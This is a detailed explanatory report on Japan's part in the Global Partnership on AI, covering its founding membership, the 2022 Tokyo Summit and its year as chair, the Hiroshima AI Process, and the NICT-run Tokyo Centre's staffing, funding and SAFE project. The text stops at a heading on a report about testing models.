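# Japan and the Global Partnership on AI: founding membership, the 2022 Tokyo Summit and the Tokyo Centre

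## What is GPAI, and how did Japan become a founding member?

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an intergovernmental body where governments and independent experts work together on practical projects about responsible AI. Fourteen countries, including Japan, and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020. Its members commit to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation that sets policy standards for mostly wealthy economies. *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025), from the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center (the Tokyo Centre), describes GPAI as now forming an integrated partnership with the OECD. The Tokyo Centre is one of three centres that support GPAI's experts, along with those in Montréal and Paris. *What is GPAI?*, a page from NICT, the Japanese research institute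 that houses the Tokyo Centre, lists 46 countries and the European Union as members in April 2026.

### From study group to partnership

The idea for GPAI came from Canada and France. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Global Affairs Canada, 2018), ministers from the two governments called for an international study group on AI that would include government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently, supported by a small permanent structure, and become a place where governments could find research findings on AI and its consequences.

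The plan was next called the International Panel on AI. Under the mandate published by Canada's Prime Minister, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request to guide AI policy. France and Canada then officially proposed GPAI at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to the OECD (2020). That October, President Macron announced that centres in Paris and Montréal and a secretariat at the OECD would support it, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

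The United States was the last G7 country to agree to join, in May 2020. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) reported that White House officials had feared the group would hurt American technology companies, even though it could not regulate them. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) dates the formal launch to the G7 technology ministers' online meeting on 28 May, but the wider group of founders did not declare the partnership created until 15 June. The founders were the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the EU, whose formal accession was still under way.

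China was not a founding member, and some people thought excluding it was the whole point of GPAI. US chief technology officer Michael Kratsios contrasted GPAI's "democratic countries" with Chinese uses of AI for social control in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an op-ed from the eve of the ministers' meeting. The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group* reported that observers saw the coalition as a counter to China. The founders wrote of shared democratic values and did not name China.

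The founding members' stated aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI", according to the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). By 2020 governments had many AI principles but knew much less about how a hospital or a small company should follow them. GPAI's experts would therefore run applied projects in which they collected cases, built tools and datasets, and tested methods, starting with AI's uses against COVID-19. This role was somewhat different from the one proposed in the 2018 statement, which was closer to a standing scientific review.

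### Who does what

GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives the original division of labour.

| Body | Who is in it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers or deputy ministers of all members | Sets the direction, admits members and has the final say |
| Steering Committee | Five government and six non-government representatives | Develops work plans and sets up working groups |
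| Multistakeholder Experts Group | All GPAI experts, about 100 to 150 people | Meets at least once a year and draws up annual reports and recommendations |
| Working groups | Experts from that larger group | Carry out the projects |
| Secretariat | A unit at the OECD in Paris | Supports the Council and the Steering Committee |
| Centres of Expertise | One in Montréal, one in Paris | Support the experts and their working groups |

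The Council's chair rotates among the member governments. GPAI had four working groups. The Montréal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI (with a subgroup on the pandemic) and on data governance, and the Paris centre, at the French computer science institute Inria, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

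A country that wants to join sends a letter of intent and endorses the OECD principles or an equivalent text, and the Council decides by a two-thirds majority. Member governments nominate some experts and others nominate themselves, but all of them serve as individuals and represent neither their country nor their employer. The projects relied largely on their voluntary work. GPAI expected six to eight hours a month from each expert over a three-year term, and they had to find funding for their own travel.

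### One project, from work plan to report

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) gives the fullest description of how a project moves from proposal to publication. The Council revised this version in November 2022, so some of the bodies have newer names. A working group proposes projects. The Steering Committee assembles the proposals into an annual work plan, consults the group about any changes, and passes the plan to the Executive Council, where member governments meet at working level. Once these governments approve the plan, the experts start work. The result may be a report, a dataset or software, and it must carry a disclaimer identifying whose views it contains.

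One example of GPAI's work is a Future of Work project, with a Japanese branch, that collected real cases of AI in workplaces. It was one of two leading projects the group chose for 2021 from six themes its members had arrived at through their own discussions. Students did the interviews because they were expected to be alert to new technology and to ask better questions about the future of work than older people would. After a first round in France, Italy, Canada and elsewhere, GPAI released the international findings at its summit in November 2021.

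*GPAI 仕事の未来 日本調査からの報告と提案* ("report and proposals from the Japanese survey"), published in March 2022, describes the part of the second round carried out by the GPAI Future of Work Japan team. In the summer of 2021 the team recruited nine students of sociology or information science and sorted them into six groups by industry. The groups approached 23 organisations, and eleven agreed to take part: three in finance, two each in local government, construction and elderly care, and one each in translation and broadcasting. The students adapted the first round's questionnaire, interviewed online until December and asked each organisation to check the facts. Anonymised records in English were to go to the project's international leaders.

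Labour shortages were the most common reason organisations gave for using AI. Several feared that staff would rely on it too heavily, or did not yet know how to divide the work between people and machines. The sample was small, and the team called the survey a trial. The students spoke to managers, developers and service providers but could not arrange interviews with trade unions or the people who use the systems, which matters in a study of work. The team asked GPAI to publish reports by country and to test whether student-led interviewing works.

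Governments did not have to respond to the proposals, which the team said were its own and not those of GPAI, the OECD or the Japanese ministries. This is normal for GPAI, whose terms of reference give members no legally binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law. Its projects therefore have influence only if people find them useful. Under the same terms, GPAI is meant to apply existing principles instead of writing new high-level norms, and its work excludes national defence.

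### Japan joins

Two ministries took Japan into GPAI. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) is responsible for telecommunications and much of Japan's international AI policy, while industrial policy belongs to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). On 16 June 2020, the day after GPAI's launch, MIC announced in *Establishment of GPAI and Participation* (2020) that it would take part together with METI.

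According to a timeline by Ichikawa (2025), MIC issued guidelines on using AI in August 2019, METI issued its own on AI governance in 2021 and 2022, and the two ministries issued joint guidelines for business in April 2024.

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which would later house the Tokyo Centre, is a public research institute under MIC. Its AI work in 2020 was technical. MIC's *AI戦略フォローアップ（総務省関連）* (2020), slides on the national AI strategy, describes a NICT system that sifts Twitter posts during disasters. Officials in Oita prefecture used it during the July 2017 floods and learned early that the water had carried away a railway bridge. Ambulance crews were also using a NICT translation app with foreign patients.

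MIC presented GPAI as the next step in work Japan had already begun. It wrote that by joining, Japan would continue contributing to discussions about putting the G20 AI Principles into practice. G20 ministers had agreed on these principles in Tsukuba in 2019, when Japan held the G20 presidency, and G20 leaders endorsed them in Osaka that June. The two are linked, since both the G20 principles and GPAI are based on the OECD's AI principles of May 2019, which consist of five values-based principles for responsible AI and five recommendations for national policy and international cooperation. Kratsios described GPAI as a club of democracies, but MIC tied it to principles that China, a G20 member, had also accepted.

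The ministry's interest began before 2019. In a later presentation, MIC traced it to April 2016, when it showed a first draft of principles for AI development to the G7's information and communications ministers at Takamatsu. That October it set up an expert council, the Conference toward AI Network Society, with METI and NICT among the observers. The council produced "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions" in July 2017, almost two years before the OECD adopted its AI principles.

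In its June 2020 slides, MIC said the OECD had already been working on AI principles under Japan's leadership. This is the ministry's account of its own success, and the dates alone don't show how much of the Japanese draft survived in the OECD text. Canada and France clearly initiated GPAI itself.

### The first two years

The same slides contain a plan for GPAI. Japan would send experts to every working group and lead the discussion there as well.

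Fourteen Japanese experts were taking part in GPAI by December 2020, three as observers, according to *令和2年度規制改革推進のための国際連携事業* (2021), a study that METI commissioned from PwC. They covered all four working groups and the pandemic subgroup, and came from universities, public research institutes and companies such as Sony, Hitachi and the AI firm Preferred Networks. Yuko Harayama, an executive director of the research institute RIKEN, co-chaired the Future of Work group with Wilhelm Bauer of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. Japan also held one of the five government seats on the Steering Committee, alongside Canada, France, Italy and the United States.

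It is harder to say whether Japan led the discussion. The best evidence is Harayama's post. The Responsible AI group's first output, presented at GPAI's opening plenary, an online meeting that Canada hosted in December 2020, also offers some support. The group gathered 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social benefit and picked 30 as promising. Two were Japanese: MIC's 2017 draft guidelines and a guide to machine learning quality from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. MIC's council reported the selection in the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2021 (Overview)* (2021). The selection was not fully independent of Japan, because Osamu Sudo of Chuo University, the council's chair according to MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書2021* (2021), was a member of the Responsible AI group.

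METI had a more commercial reason to pay attention, which PwC gave as the purpose of the study: talks in forums like GPAI might lead to de facto international standards that Japanese companies would have to adapt to. The experts and officials from both ministries met online five times between September 2020 and February 2021 to share information.

The experts liked GPAI's attention to real cases and the freedom to choose their subjects. They were less happy with the arrangements in Japan. As volunteers, they did not know how far their responsibility went or whether they should clear positions with the government first. They were also unsure whether to propose what they personally thought important or what fitted Japan's policy priorities. Some wanted the government to decide what it needed GPAI for. One comment was that Japan could do more than follow European debates if it kept supplying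 its own cases, because discussion of those cases might centre on Japan.

PwC advised staying in GPAI, telling Japanese companies and researchers what it was doing, and collecting good Japanese cases to feed into its work. METI continued with at least the first two. In a follow-up study for the ministry, PwC recorded another year of sending experts to the working groups, another round of domestic meetings and a public symposium.

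## What happened at the 2022 Tokyo Summit and during Japan's year as chair?

Japan took over from France as GPAI's Lead Chair at a summit in Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022, and handed over to India in New Delhi in December 2023. The Lead Chair presides over the Council with help from the previous and next chairs. The Council picks the next chair about a year ahead. It chose Japan in November 2021, according to METI's summit slides, *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022).

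| Year | Outgoing chair | Lead Chair | Incoming chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Canada | France | Japan |
| 2023 | France | Japan | India |
| 2024 | Japan | India | Serbia |

A country hosts GPAI's annual summit at the start of its term as chair. Yoichi Iida, the MIC official who co-chaired GPAI's Steering Committee for Japan, explained this at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023, according to Digital Watch's transcript. The Tokyo Summit therefore opened Japan's year, and ministers did not meet again until India's term began.

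### Two days in Tokyo

MIC was the main organiser and METI co-hosted. The summit was GPAI's third annual meeting and its first in Asia (MIC, *Holding GPAI Summit 2022 in Japan*, 2022). About 300 people came to the Hotel Chinzanso and roughly as many joined online, according to MIC's report on the results, *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022). Canada and Slovenia sent ministers. France, India, Brazil, Singapore and the Czech Republic took part at ministerial or deputy level, some by video.

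The ministerial meeting filled the second morning. Kunimitsu Ayano, MIC's Parliamentary Vice-Minister, chaired it, and 24 countries and the EU took part, according to MIC's *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022). METI's minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, also had a leading role, as GPAI's profile *Yasutoshi Nishimura* lists him as Lead Council Co-Chair for 2022–2023.

GPAI's experts held their plenary on the first afternoon, and the four working groups ran public sessions alongside the official meetings. InfoCom Research's *GPAI（Global Partnership on AI）関連調査 最終報告書* (2023), a study for METI, describes the work the experts had finished that year. One project concerned whether the systems that recommend social media posts lead users towards terrorist and violent content. Outside researchers have trouble answering this because they cannot run experiments on the platform. GPAI's experts proposed that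 researchers and company engineers agree on a study design, carry it out inside the company, and publish the results. The experts discussed the idea with several governments in 2022, including Japan's.

PwC had earlier advised METI to contribute good Japanese examples to GPAI's work, and at least one appeared in the 2022 reports. The group on innovation and commercialisation described how Japan's national agricultural research organisation used AI to manage the quality of mandarin juice. The system calculates acidity and sugar content to find the best day for the harvest.

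The summit also had 21 side events, twelve of them with Japanese hosts. At one session on the future of work, café workers who operate robots remotely took part through their robots. At Fujitsu's session on disasters, staff described AI that forecasts disasters from live observations and assesses damage from satellite images, and said there is often too little disaster data to train such systems well. METI compared AI governance in Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which all relied on guidance instead of binding law. NICT presented its work on machine translation.

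### The Ministers' Declaration

Ministers in Tokyo adopted a text that MIC calls GPAI's first ministerial declaration and credits to Japan's initiative. Iida said in Kyoto that Japan had wanted a declaration because GPAI found it hard to get its message across to the rest of the world. GPAI's *Ministers' Declaration* (2022) has thirteen short paragraphs and mostly uses verbs such as "welcome" and "reaffirm".

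The firm decisions came from the Council meeting itself. MIC's report lists them:

- The Council admitted Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye, which brought GPAI to 29 members including the EU.
- It revised the terms of reference.
- It approved the work plan and budget for 2023.
- It added the use of AI for a resilient society, which Japan had proposed, to GPAI's three existing priority themes of climate change, health and human rights.

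The revised terms were meant to bring governments and experts closer together and to prepare a way to fund projects. Ministers welcomed "further engagement from Members" in financing GPAI, including its secretariat and a "proposed pooled fund" for projects, but their declaration contains no sum, contributor or date. Canada and France had been providing the base budget for projects, so a working fund would have significantly changed how projects were funded.

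Ministers also noted that the OECD had created a Working Party on AI Governance, and wrote that it complemented GPAI's project-based approach. The situation was more awkward than this wording suggested, because the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat and now had its own intergovernmental group on AI policy, with many of the same countries in it. Less than two years later, GPAI's members agreed to merge GPAI with the OECD's AI work.

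The other paragraphs are mostly general. Ministers reaffirmed the OECD AI Principles and opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI that conflicts with their shared values, but did not define such use or agree on what to do about it. They encouraged member governments to work closely with the experts and invited other countries to help promote GPAI's values. They also supported Japan's "intention" to promote a resilient society through AI. That wording commits the other members to very little, but the Council made a resilient society a priority theme, which gave the experts something to organise their projects around.

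The declaration does not mention generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Ministers adopted the declaration eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

People at the summit already knew about foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the one ChatGPT runs on. The experts' report that month, as InfoCom Research summarised it, included the social significance of these models among its recommended priorities. Osamu Sudo, a Japanese member of the Responsible AI group, talked about them at a side event. In October, GPAI's Japanese experts had discussed the legal and ethical problems of image generators at a roundtable held as part of METI's study, and some suggested a system for checking whether a person or an AI had made a picture. Ministers took note of the experts' recommendations in one sentence,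 without giving details of any of them.

### What Japan did as chair

Little is documented about Japan's work as chair after the summit. The main account is a speech in Kyoto by Iida, who was one of the people responsible for that work. Iida said Japan had concentrated on the declaration, the new priority theme, and the side events that gave experts a larger audience. All three were part of the summit, so they were complete within the first two days of the term. Iida also said Japan had tried to connect GPAI with other international work, above all in the G7. That effort continued through 2023.

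GPAI's profile *Yoichi Iida* confirms that Iida co-chaired the Steering Committee. By 2023 the committee had six expert seats and six government seats, including one for an emerging or developing country. Iida's co-chair was Inma Martinez, an expert nominated by Spain who led the Multistakeholder Experts Group.

Japan's theme entered the work programme. In November 2023 GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) listed nine projects under "resilient society", five of them new proposals. The experts' description of the theme suited Japan well, covering disaster response, digital models of the planet that warn of danger, and shrinking and ageing populations. The projects were less closely related, and included AI adoption by small companies, intellectual property, AI literacy for factory workers and public registers of government algorithms. None of the nine had disasters in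 its title. Four were continuing projects, so the theme was partly a new label for existing work.

Japan, as chair, seems to have played a smaller part in GPAI's response to ChatGPT. Martinez wrote in the same report that the American government members asked for a quick analysis of generative AI, and that Martinez then convened the working groups' co-chairs in January 2023. The result was an online town hall on 15 May, where governments asked the experts about copyright, the risks that existing rules did not cover, and how people could recognise AI-generated content. The meeting also led to the proposal for Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE), the first GPAI project to span all the working groups.

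A workshop in Montréal followed in September, based on an idea from the Montréal centre. Eighty people from 18 countries worked in mixed teams of officials and experts and came up with 44 proposals. The organisers had planned a third track on climate change, one of GPAI's official priorities, but cancelled it because too few people signed up. Both events brought governments and experts into direct contact, as ministers had encouraged in Tokyo. Japan chaired GPAI at the time, but the accounts of how the events came about credit the United States, the experts and the support centres.

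The pooled fund made much less progress. In Kyoto in October 2023, eleven months after the summit, Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, said that a pooled mechanism was now going to complement the French and Canadian money, which suggests that it was not yet doing so. A month later the experts still described the base funding as money from Canada and France, and they asked other governments to adopt and pay for new projects. The fund is also absent from the declaration that ministers adopted in New Delhi. It may have received contributions that these documents leave out, but they contain no evidence that it paid for a project during Japan's term.

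### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan's influence on GPAI is easiest to trace through the G7, whose presidency it also held in 2023. The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April and planned further talks on generative AI, covering governance, intellectual property, transparency and disinformation, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure, standards* (2023). At the Hiroshima summit in May, G7 leaders told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year. According to MIC's summary of the leaders' text, a G7 working group would run the process in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI.

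Iida chaired that working group too. *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (Iida, 2024) also lists Iida as chair of the OECD's committee on digital economy policy, so one MIC official had a leading role in all three organisations involved. This probably made it easier to write GPAI into the G7's plans, although Canada and France, which initiated GPAI, were also G7 members and had their own reasons to want it included.

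The experts' annual report presents the G7's request as a follow-up to their town hall, held four days before the Hiroshima summit opened. The dates offer little support for a causal link. According to MIC's summary, G7 ministers and leaders both encouraged work at the OECD and GPAI that spring, and the ministers had met two weeks before the town hall.

On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the process's main texts, which were a set of guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code asks developers to test for risks before and after release, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and help users identify AI-generated content. The leaders also called on ministers to strengthen project-based cooperation with GPAI and other organisations, according to the ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025).

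On 1 December the G7's digital ministers combined four parts into a "Comprehensive Policy Framework": an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and project-based cooperation (ministers' statement, G7 2023). The OECD secretariat wrote the report, and the G7 governments agreed on the principles and the code. For the fourth part, GPAI and other bodies were to run projects that would help put the results into practice.

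The ministers pointed to two sources of such projects. The first was the Global Challenge to Build Trust in the Age of Generative AI, a competition that GPAI was organising with the OECD, UNESCO and others. Entrants would propose ways to counter disinformation, the most promising would get resources to build a prototype, and successful prototypes would go to trial. In October, Paic was still inviting partners to join the challenge. The second was a group of projects on generative AI that a "forthcoming GPAI Tokyo Center" would support. The G7 was already counting on that centre before GPAI's own Council approved it later in the month.

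In these passages the ministers recognised a role for GPAI but did not give it orders. They "welcome" the projects and "expect" them to help evaluate new technologies. GPAI's experts responded mainly by matching the G7's concerns with work they already had. Martinez reported 18 solutions to ten areas of concern, and some of the solutions predated the process. One was a proposal that any company releasing a new foundation model should also have to supply a tool that detects the model's output. Martinez said in Kyoto that the experts had presented this idea in the US Congress and the European Parliament and that it was entering the EU's AI Act, though this is the experts' own claim about their influence.

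### The handover in New Delhi

GPAI's ministers next met in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, and India took over as Lead Chair. In the *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they acknowledged "noteworthy progress" under Japan's leadership, but the only example they gave was "significant efforts" to strengthen GPAI as a diverse and inclusive initiative. They thanked India, the secretariat, the support centres and the Executive Council for the Montréal workshop and other meetings between governments and experts.

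This time the ministers discussed generative AI. They wrote that GPAI had a pivotal role in dealing with it through applied projects, and listed risks such as disinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights. They also acknowledged GPAI's contribution to the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process. Sustainable agriculture became a priority theme, as "resilient society" had the year before. Ministers also supported India's plan to widen access to computing power, data and other resources for AI research.

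Ministers sounded confident about GPAI's future in the declaration, promising to strengthen its "independent and unique identity". But the agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to end that month. According to GPAI's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), members spent 2023 trying to negotiate a new agreement, failed, and extended the old one for six months, until 30 June 2024. It is unclear how much Japan, as chair, could have done about this.

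In New Delhi, the members welcomed the chair's proposal to set up a small working group on GPAI's structure, and this group's work led to the merger with the OECD. Ministers also approved Japan's proposal for a support centre in Tokyo, according to NICT's *Overview of GPAI*.

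## Why was a GPAI centre set up in Tokyo, and how does it work?

Japan proposed the Tokyo Centre to help GPAI's experts with projects on generative AI, above all those that put the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct into practice. Ministers approved the proposal on 13 December 2023, and NICT opened the centre on 1 July 2024. Two days later, GPAI's members met in New Delhi and announced the merger with the OECD's AI work. The centre has therefore operated for nearly all its existence in a different structure from the one Japan designed it for.

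### From proposal to opening

The government's official reasons for setting up the centre were to support research on how to carry out the Hiroshima principles and code, and to help gather evidence for policy on generative AI, according to NICT's *Establishment of GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024). MIC's *Establishment of the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2024) presents the proposal as a response to the G7 statements of October and December 2023. Japan had led the G7's work that year and helped to write those statements.

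In its budget for fiscal 2024, MIC also gave an economic reason for the centre. It said the centre's research would let Japan take part in making international rules for generative AI, and that this would help Japanese industry. PwC had justified METI's attention to GPAI similarly in 2021.

According to slides NICT produced in November 2024, GPAI's members also agreed at the December 2023 meetings that the Tokyo centre would support SAFE, the experts' new project on the safety of generative AI. This was the centre's first assignment, and it did not yet have an office.

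NICT also said in these slides that it was a suitable host because, as an AI research institute, it could offer GPAI technical knowledge that the existing centres lacked, and its own researchers would learn what experts abroad were working on. The claim about technical knowledge is hard to accept as it stands, because the Paris centre is part of Inria, a national computer science institute. The benefit to NICT's researchers seems more plausible.

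NICT appointed Yuko Harayama, a professor emeritus of Tohoku University, as Secretary General. Harayama had co-chaired GPAI's Future of Work group and, before that, had been deputy director of the OECD's directorate for science, technology and industry and a full-time member of the Japanese government's council on science policy. This experience was useful because the job involved dealing with GPAI, the OECD and Japanese ministries. Harayama still led the centre in June 2026, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026).

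### What the centre does

The centre gives "operational and administrative assistance" to GPAI experts' research and projects, according to NICT's *Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community*. Most of the experts are volunteers, so somebody else has to organise meetings, sign contracts and keep projects moving.

NICT's *公募情報* ("recruitment information"), a series of job notices, shows what this involved in fiscal 2026:

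| Post | Number | Hours | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | Full time | Strategy, project coordination, networks in Japan and abroad, research on AI governance and international rules |
| Analyst | 1 | Full time | Following AI technology and policy, setting up and supporting international projects |
| Administrator | 3 | Full time | Contracts, publicity, enquiries |
| Research aide | 1 | Six hours a week | Collecting literature and data, preparing meetings |
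| Student research assistant | 3 | Six hours a week | Surveying literature, helping to track projects |

Most of this is secretariat work, with some policy research. NICT required the administrators to have three years' experience with contracts at research institutions or similar bodies. It wanted the analyst to have fluent working English and preferably two years' work in an English-speaking country. Even the part-time aide needed basic knowledge of AI, and NICT asked the students for a record of AI research.

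The notices add up to nine posts, five of them full time. This isn't the size of the staff, because NICT may have advertised some jobs twice and other people already worked there. All the contracts run to 31 March 2027, and NICT can renew them for up to five years in total. Mitsuhiro Hishida, a deputy director general of the centre, opened the May 2026 meeting described in NICT's *Report on the Kickoff Meeting for the FY2026 Student-led Field Research Programme* (2026). Harayama took three other staff members to an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The centre is probably quite small, though NICT's notices and news reports don't give a total.

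Neither NICT nor MIC lists regulating companies or testing models for the government among the centre's tasks. Japan established a separate body for safety assessment, the Japan AI Safety Institute (AISI), in February 2024. Harayama visited AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, on 26 July to report on the new centre and discuss possible cooperation.

NICT's *Exchange of views on future cooperation with Japan AISI* describes how AISI and the Tokyo Centre differ. AISI, a national institute, worked on safety assessment with government support and had begun to cooperate with similar institutes abroad. The Tokyo Centre was about to support SAFE, in which experts from many countries would look at AI safety from a global perspective.

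Harayama and Murakami agreed to discuss technical and policy questions and to analyse trends in the international debate. NICT did not report a joint project or a timetable. The two bodies stayed in contact, and Harayama spoke on behalf of all three GPAI centres at a forum that AISI and Japan's Cabinet Office hosted in Hiroshima in January 2026, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026).

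### Who runs it and who pays

MIC sponsors the centre, sets the policy, finds money and represents Japan in GPAI. NICT runs the centre, employs the staff and houses them at its Innovation Center in Nihonbashi, central Tokyo. When Harayama visited MIC's minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, nine days after the opening, Matsumoto promised the whole ministry's continuing support, according to NICT's *Courtesy call on Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications Matsumoto* (2024).

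This arrangement creates some tension, because GPAI's experts are supposed to speak for themselves, but the centre that helps them belongs to an institute under a ministry that promotes the Hiroshima process. Japan is not unusual in this respect, since Canada and France also fund the centres in their own countries.

The centre's exact budget is unclear. MIC funds it from a budget line for international cooperation on data flows, which also pays for work in the G7 and on internet governance. That line was 140 million yen in fiscal 2024 and 300 million in 2025, according to MIC, which requested 300 million again for 2026. The increase may reflect the cost of the centre's first full year, but MIC's total spending may not have risen if it spent most of a separate 200 million yen in 2024, which it had for international AI rule-making from the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget.

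In its fiscal 2024 budget request, *規制改革推進のための国際連携事業*, METI asked for 210 million yen to pay the OECD for running both GPAI and a framework on cross-border data flows. The centre in Tokyo was covered by MIC's budget line instead.

NICT's longer-term plans also include the centre. When MIC set goals for the institute's next planning period, it mentioned the centre among the newer tasks that NICT had taken on beyond research. NICT (2026) shows the centre's secretariat in its organisation chart for April 2026 to March 2031. Its inclusion in these plans makes early closure less likely but doesn't guarantee funding for all five years.

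The Tokyo Centre works with the two older centres, CEIMIA in Montréal and Inria in Paris. In New Delhi in July 2024, Harayama asked both for help, and the three centres exchanged information in informal sessions, according to NICT's *Participation in GPAI Mid-year Summit and Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024). They have since organised events together, and at the June 2026 Plenary their heads jointly presented the results of projects that all three had carried out.

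### The merger with the OECD

The extended agreement on hosting GPAI's secretariat was due to end the day before the Tokyo Centre opened. The working group on GPAI's structure, which began with 18 members, met five times between January and May 2024 to find a lasting solution. It gave the Executive Council two options:

- GPAI could keep its existing structure and have a secretariat outside the OECD.
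- GPAI and the OECD could form a joint partnership on AI under the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the joint partnership on 7 March, according to GPAI. On 4 June it approved the detailed proposal on condition that the text clarified the role of the support centres. Ministers had until 28 June to comment in writing, after which the proposal would count as approved. Members announced the result at the New Delhi summit on 3 and 4 July. Harayama introduced the Tokyo Centre there, after the main decisions about its new position had been made.

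One argument for merging was that a joint secretariat would be cheaper. Countries that do not pay into the OECD's core budget would pay an initial fee of €20,000 a year, down from €54,000 under the old arrangement. Japan, as an OECD member, already contributes to that budget.

All members have equal standing, whether they came from GPAI, the OECD or both. India and Senegal, for example, are not in the OECD but have the same say as its members over GPAI's work programme and the admission of new countries. Decisions require consensus. This equality is limited, however, because the partnership follows OECD rules of procedure and its budget is part of the OECD's overall budget.

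The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries at the partnership's start, while NICT counted 45 participants, apparently because it included the EU. Malta and Saudi Arabia later brought the number of countries to 46, and ministers welcomed both at a Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 (GPAI, 2026). Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so Kratsios's 2020 description of GPAI as a group of democratic countries no longer fits. Under the merger agreement, a new member must commit to the values in the OECD's AI recommendation, and all existing members must consent to its joining.

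The merger also changed GPAI's bodies. The Plenary, which includes all members, now does most of the governing and meets at least twice a year. A smaller Steering Group prepares its decisions, and ministers meet in the Council to give general direction. GPAI's experts and the OECD's network of AI experts now form a single Expert Community, which the OECD secretariat coordinates.

Each of the three centres has a seat on the Steering Group and attends the Plenary as an observer. The centres can therefore propose projects and argue for them, but they have no part in the final decision, because the Steering Group has no decision-making power and observers cannot take part in the Plenary's decisions. Their own countries continue to fund them. In mid-2024 GPAI had no plans for a fourth centre but left the possibility open.

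A project can now take one of two routes. For reports in the partnership's official work programme, the OECD secretariat writes an outline with the experts and takes comments from the Steering Group and the Plenary. The Plenary must approve the finished report before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos.

Experts and centres can also run projects outside the programme. They notify members through the secretariat, and members have three weeks to comment. The results appear under a separate brand that shows a link to GPAI without implying that governments have approved them. The partnership's budget does not cover this work, so a centre has to pay for it from national funds or find partners. NICT distinguishes "GPAI projects" from "GPAI-associated projects" in its job notices, which seems to reflect the same division.

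This gives the Tokyo Centre more freedom than its observer status suggests. If Japan is willing to pay for a project, the Centre can start it without waiting for all the members to agree. But such a project carries less authority, and governments may be less likely to notice the results.

### The centre's names

The centre has had several names in a short time:

| Period | Name | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
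| 2021 | Centre of Expertise | GPAI, for the centres in Montréal and Paris |
| December 2023 | GPAI Tokyo Center | G7 ministers, for the planned centre |
| Fiscal 2024 budget | GPAI Japan Centre (provisional name) | MIC |
| July 2024 to about March 2026 | GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, or Tokyo ESC | NICT and MIC |
| From about April 2026 | Tokyo Centre of the GPAI Expert Community | NICT |

The latest name change probably came at the start of Japan's fiscal year, on 1 April 2026. GPAI's Council referred to the three "Centres of the GPAI Expert Community" on 20 February, but NICT's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which describes that meeting, kept the old name. So did an MIC organisation chart showing NICT as of March 2026. NICT used the new name in its chart for the period beginning in April, and in its news by 14 May. The new name fits the merged structure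 better, since the centres now belong to the Expert Community.

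## What has the Tokyo Centre produced?

The Tokyo Centre's main finished work is two expert reports and a searchable database of AI risks and safeguards, which came out of SAFE, its project on the safety of generative AI. The centre also hosted an international workshop in May 2025, and two of the workshop's five proposals became projects in 2026. The centre and its partners describe this work in some detail but don't name any government or company that has used the results.

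### How SAFE worked

SAFE's purpose was to find practical ways to make commercial generative AI safe. The plan had three steps, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *SAFE Project*:

1. **Identify:** map the companies and initiatives working on AI safety.
2. **Assess and coordinate:** judge how effective and feasible their solutions are, and arrange collaboration.
3. **Deploy:** present solutions to GPAI's members and international partners.

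GPAI experts Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes led the project and set up three tracks between July and September 2024. Martinez took two on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), one on their technical safety and one on the data used to build them. Hodes took the third, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

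The centre invited about 400 GPAI and OECD experts, and 18 joined. They first met in October 2024, and the working groups held seven meetings. The centre reported on progress to GPAI's members in November and at a summit in Serbia in December, and it considers SAFE to have ended that year. The groups had about three months, which probably helps explain why they produced a review and a catalogue and did not test any AI systems themselves.

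### The report on testing models

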